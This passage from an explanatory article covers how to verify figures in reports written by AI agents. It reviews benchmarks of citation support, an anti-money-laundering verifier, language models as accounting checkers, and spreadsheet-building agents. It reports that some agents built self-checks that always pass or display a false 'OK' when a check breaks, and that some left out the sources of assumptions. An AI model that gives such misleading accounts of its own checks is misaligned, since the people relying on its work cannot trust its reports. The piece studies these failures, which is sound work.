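| UN and WHO reports, claims supported | 27.6 | 74.5 | 50.9 |
| AI papers, numbers found | 45.3 | 64.7 | 65.9 |
| AI papers, claims supported | 36.1 | 82.4 | 45.5 |

On the AI papers, Nomad and o3-deep-research scored almost the same for matching numbers, but Nomad scored 37 points lower for support. Part of that gap could come from missing citations, since an uncited claim scores 30 out of 100 for support. Still, a report's score for matching numbers is a poor guide to whether its sources support its claims.

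Nomad also checks each finding before it writes the report. A second agent receives the finding without its citations or the first agent's reasoning, splits it into separate claims and searches for evidence on each. If the agent reaches its limit without a verdict, the claim scores 0. The ACCORD checker does the opposite and approves an action when the evidence is unclear. Scoring 0 is the right default for invented inputs, because there is often no evidence for or against them.

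This check comes too early to cover everything in the report. In one run, the second agent accepted a finding that hiring more health and care workers could soften the effects of automation, but noted that the effect on labour's share of national income was still an inference and needed its own modelling. The report's outline nevertheless included a figure for that effect in a section of scenario figures. A check for invented inputs therefore has to cover the final text as well as the research behind it.

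### How much checking reduces wrong numbers

*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) measures wrong numbers in an anti-money-laundering (AML) system that combines several kinds of check. Banks' monitoring software produces large numbers of alerts about suspicious payments, and the system recommends whether to dismiss, monitor or escalate each one and gives written reasons. The researchers used synthetic data, mainly a public set of 20,000 alerts modelled on a Danish bank's records.

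After the model writes its reasons, a verifier rejects any response that cites evidence the model did not receive or gives amounts or dates that conflict with the evidence. It returns the specific error to the model for correction, such as a total that disagrees with a particular transaction record. The full system adds counterfactual checks, which change or remove a piece of evidence and run the model again. If the model still cites a document that was removed, its explanation did not depend on that document.

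| System | Numerical inconsistency | Valid citations | Sentences supported by their citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model without retrieval | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| With retrieval | 0.06 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| With retrieval and counterfactual checks | 0.03 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

Numerical inconsistency covers wrong amounts, totals, thresholds and time order. Retrieval nearly halved it, and the full system halved it again. Torres and colleagues credit the second drop to the counterfactual checks and the verifier together. But according to their description, the verifier ran in all three systems, so the comparison can't show how much it contributed. If the verifier was rejecting invented citations, it is also hard to explain why so few citations were valid without retrieval, unless many of the repairs failed.

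The study does not name its language models, and a bank's real records would be less tidy than its synthetic ones. Still, the study is reasonable evidence that documents and checks together reduce wrong numbers. Measuring the effect of verification alone would require running the same system with the verifier switched off.

### Language models as checkers

Fixed rules catch only the errors their author anticipated, so a company might prefer to use a second language model as the checker. *FINVERBENCH* (Panda, 2026) tested this on the published accounts of 43 large American companies. Panda changed one number in some copies, such as the net income in one statement but not in another, and asked each model whether the figures were consistent. The main test had 43 clean sets of accounts and 62 with an error. Fourteen models completed it, as did a rule-based program that checks 15 accounting relationships.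 The table covers six of the models and the program.

| Checker | Errors caught | Clean accounts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program | 52% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50% | 21% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 94% | 74% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 95% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% |

Nine of the fourteen models flagged at least 95 per cent of the clean accounts, so a warning from one of them has almost no value. If 5 of every 100 real sets of accounts contained an error, GPT-4.1 would flag all 5, along with about 91 of the 95 clean ones.

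Few of these false alarms came from bad arithmetic. For Cisco, GPT-4.1 correctly added cash, unpaid customer bills and inventory to get $18.2 billion, then reported a conflict with total current assets of $35.0 billion. The simplified accounts left out other current assets, such as prepaid expenses, that made up the difference. In 39 of its 41 false alarms, the model found a real difference of this kind but wrongly reported it as an error.

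The prompt probably contributed, because it gave the models a checklist of simplified relationships, some of which hold only when every item is visible. Panda warns against reading the results as a ranking. Claude Sonnet 4's perfect score also depended on a flaw in the test. Some altered values stood out because they had decimals in accounts that otherwise used whole millions. After Panda rounded them, the model caught 79 per cent of the errors, still without a false alarm. Because the test included only 43 clean accounts, the model's true rate of false alarms could be as high as 8 per cent.

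Panda extended the program from 15 relationships to 30. The larger version caught every error, but it also flagged every clean set of accounts because it too treated missing items as zero.

Even a perfect checker of this kind would pass the agent's ticket model, because its figures all agree with each other. A checking model is more useful when it is given the cited source along with the figure and asked a narrow question, such as whether the source gives 0.2 hours per ticket. If the answer is no, the figure remains unverified, which does less harm than wrongly calling it an error.

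### Assumptions with no source to match

Matching figures to sources can't verify an estimate of the share of tickets that untried software will answer. A careful analyst can only state that the figure is a judgement and record what it is based on.

Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026) found that agents running inside Excel often omitted the sources of assumptions and the notes explaining formulas when they built financial workbooks, more so than the same models in their developers' web products. Their paper, *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*, presents MBABench-2.0, a set of 101 tasks in which agents build a workbook from instructions and data. They graded the work of more than 20 agents against 129 criteria, which cover whether a workbook's answers are right and how easily another person can check and reuse it. The best agent, OpenAI's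 Codex with GPT-6 Astra, passed 16 per cent of the tasks.

The tasks in this test supply the assumptions, so when a source is missing, the agent has usually failed to copy information it had. The next reader still can't tell a supplied assumption from one the agent made up. Professional codes for financial models already address part of this problem. According to Poeltl and colleagues, these codes broadly agree on principles such as stating units and keeping the key assumptions in one place.

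Agents' own checks are no substitute for a record of where an assumption came from. In one task, Codex with Astra set each forecast to the average of the past five years, then tested whether it lay between the lowest and highest of those years, which an average always does. In another workbook, by Grok 4.6, a summary cell displayed "OK" if no check read "FAIL", so a check that broke and returned an error message did not count as a failure. Poeltl and colleagues found the same kind of false "OK" in dozens of workbooks.

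A useful record of the ticket model's three assumptions might look like this. It uses the earlier values and ranges, which the desk manager has agreed to vouch for.

| Input | Estimate and range | Basis | Owner and date | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours per ticket | 0.2 (0.15 to 0.25) | Experience of the desk | Desk manager, 5 October | Timing 100 tickets |
| Hourly wage | $40 ($36 to $44) | Typical pay for the job | Desk manager, 5 October | Payroll records |
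| Share automated | 50% (30% to 70%) | Types of ticket received | Desk manager, 5 October | A trial of the software |

The owner should be a person, so that someone can answer questions about the figure next month. The date matters because wages and software change. If the agent fills in the basis and the owner itself, the record is no better as evidence than an invented citation. An entry such as "industry experience" gives the manager nothing to check. Under the rule, the figure becomes a labelled estimate only when the named person confirms it.

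A confirmed estimate can still be wrong. In the example, the desk manager expects 50 per cent of tickets to be automated, but the true share is 40 per cent. But the manager who decides on the purchase can now ask the desk manager why they expect that share, and can see which test would measure it.

### How a derived figure takes its status

A derived figure can be no better supported than its weakest input. Before anyone confirms the assumptions, the figures in the ticket model have these statuses:

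| Figure | Where it comes from | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 120,000 tickets | Matches the company's records | Verified |
| $300,000 annual fee | Matches the quotation | Verified |
| Fee of $2.50 per ticket | Fee divided by tickets | Verified |
| 0.2 hours, $40 an hour, 50% automated | Assumed | Unverified |
| $960,000 cost of the work | Tickets × hours × wage | Unverified |
| $180,000 net saving | All five inputs | Unverified |

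Two of the five inputs are verified, but calling the net saving "40 per cent verified" would be misleading, because an error in any of the other three can reverse the recommendation.

A spreadsheet can apply this rule automatically. The analyst codes each input as 0 if it is unverified, 1 if it is a labelled estimate and 2 if it is verified, and each derived figure takes the lowest code among its inputs. The inputs to the net saving are coded 2, 0, 0, 0 and 2, so the net saving is coded 0. It stays at 0 if only the wage is confirmed against the payroll. Once the desk manager has also confirmed the other two assumptions, it rises to 1 and becomes a labelled estimate. It can reach 2 only after a trial and some timing of tickets. A result that the agent pasted in as a static value has no inputs, so it stays at 0.

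The verified fee of $2.50 per ticket is useful on its own, because the software pays for itself only if it saves at least that much in staff time per ticket, averaged over all tickets. The agent's assumptions imply a saving of $4.00 (0.2 × $40 × 50 per cent), and the true values give $2.16. A manager who doesn't know any of the three inputs can still ask the supplier for evidence that the saving is at least $2.50.

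An unverified input can still allow a firm conclusion when its possible values have a limit. Suppose the company has measured the hours and the wage, and knows that the tickets cost $648,000 a year to answer. If the software cost $700,000, the manager could reject it without estimating the share automated, since even automating every ticket would save less than the fee. The manager would know that the net saving was negative, though its exact amount would still be unverified.

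The formula needs checking too. The ticket model assumes that the automated tickets take as long as the others. Software may handle mostly short requests, such as forgotten passwords, in which case automating half the tickets would save less than half the hours. The net saving could then be wrong even if all five inputs were verified. Repeating the calculation won't reveal this error, so the assumption belongs in the record with the others.

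### What the rule costs

If a report contains 200 figures and a person needs five minutes to trace each one, checking them all takes nearly 17 hours. If a program can match 150 of them to their sources, about four hours of work remain. Programs that only compare numbers are very fast, but those that call a language model for each repair are slower and more expensive. Torres and colleagues suggest using their full set of checks only for the riskiest or most doubtful alerts and limiting the number of repairs. The equivalent for a cost model is to start with the inputs that could change the decision, such as the share automated.

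The rule also leads readers to discount true figures, because a correct number without a tag looks the same as an invented one, and an agent's estimate may turn out to be good. If the agent's figures for the support desk were right, waiting three months for a trial would cost the company $45,000 in lost savings. With the true values, buying the software for a year without a trial would cost it $40,800. Whether to wait depends on how likely each case is, how much the trial costs and whether the supplier would allow the company to cancel early. An unverified figure may be good enough for a cheap decision that the company can easily reverse.

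Readers may also ignore the marks or misunderstand them. Solatorio warns that people could take a mark on one number as a guarantee of the whole answer, and leaves tests with readers to future work. The experiments on citations are discouraging. In one, participants checked the citations in fewer than one answer in ten. If most of the numbers on a page carry warnings, readers may stop noticing them.

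Readers are less likely to miss that a result is unverified if the agent includes this in the sentence that gives the result. For example, it could write, "The estimated net saving is $180,000 a year, but this is unverified because it depends on three assumed inputs." A company could also have its software withhold the recommendation until a named person has confirmed those inputs or accepted the risk.
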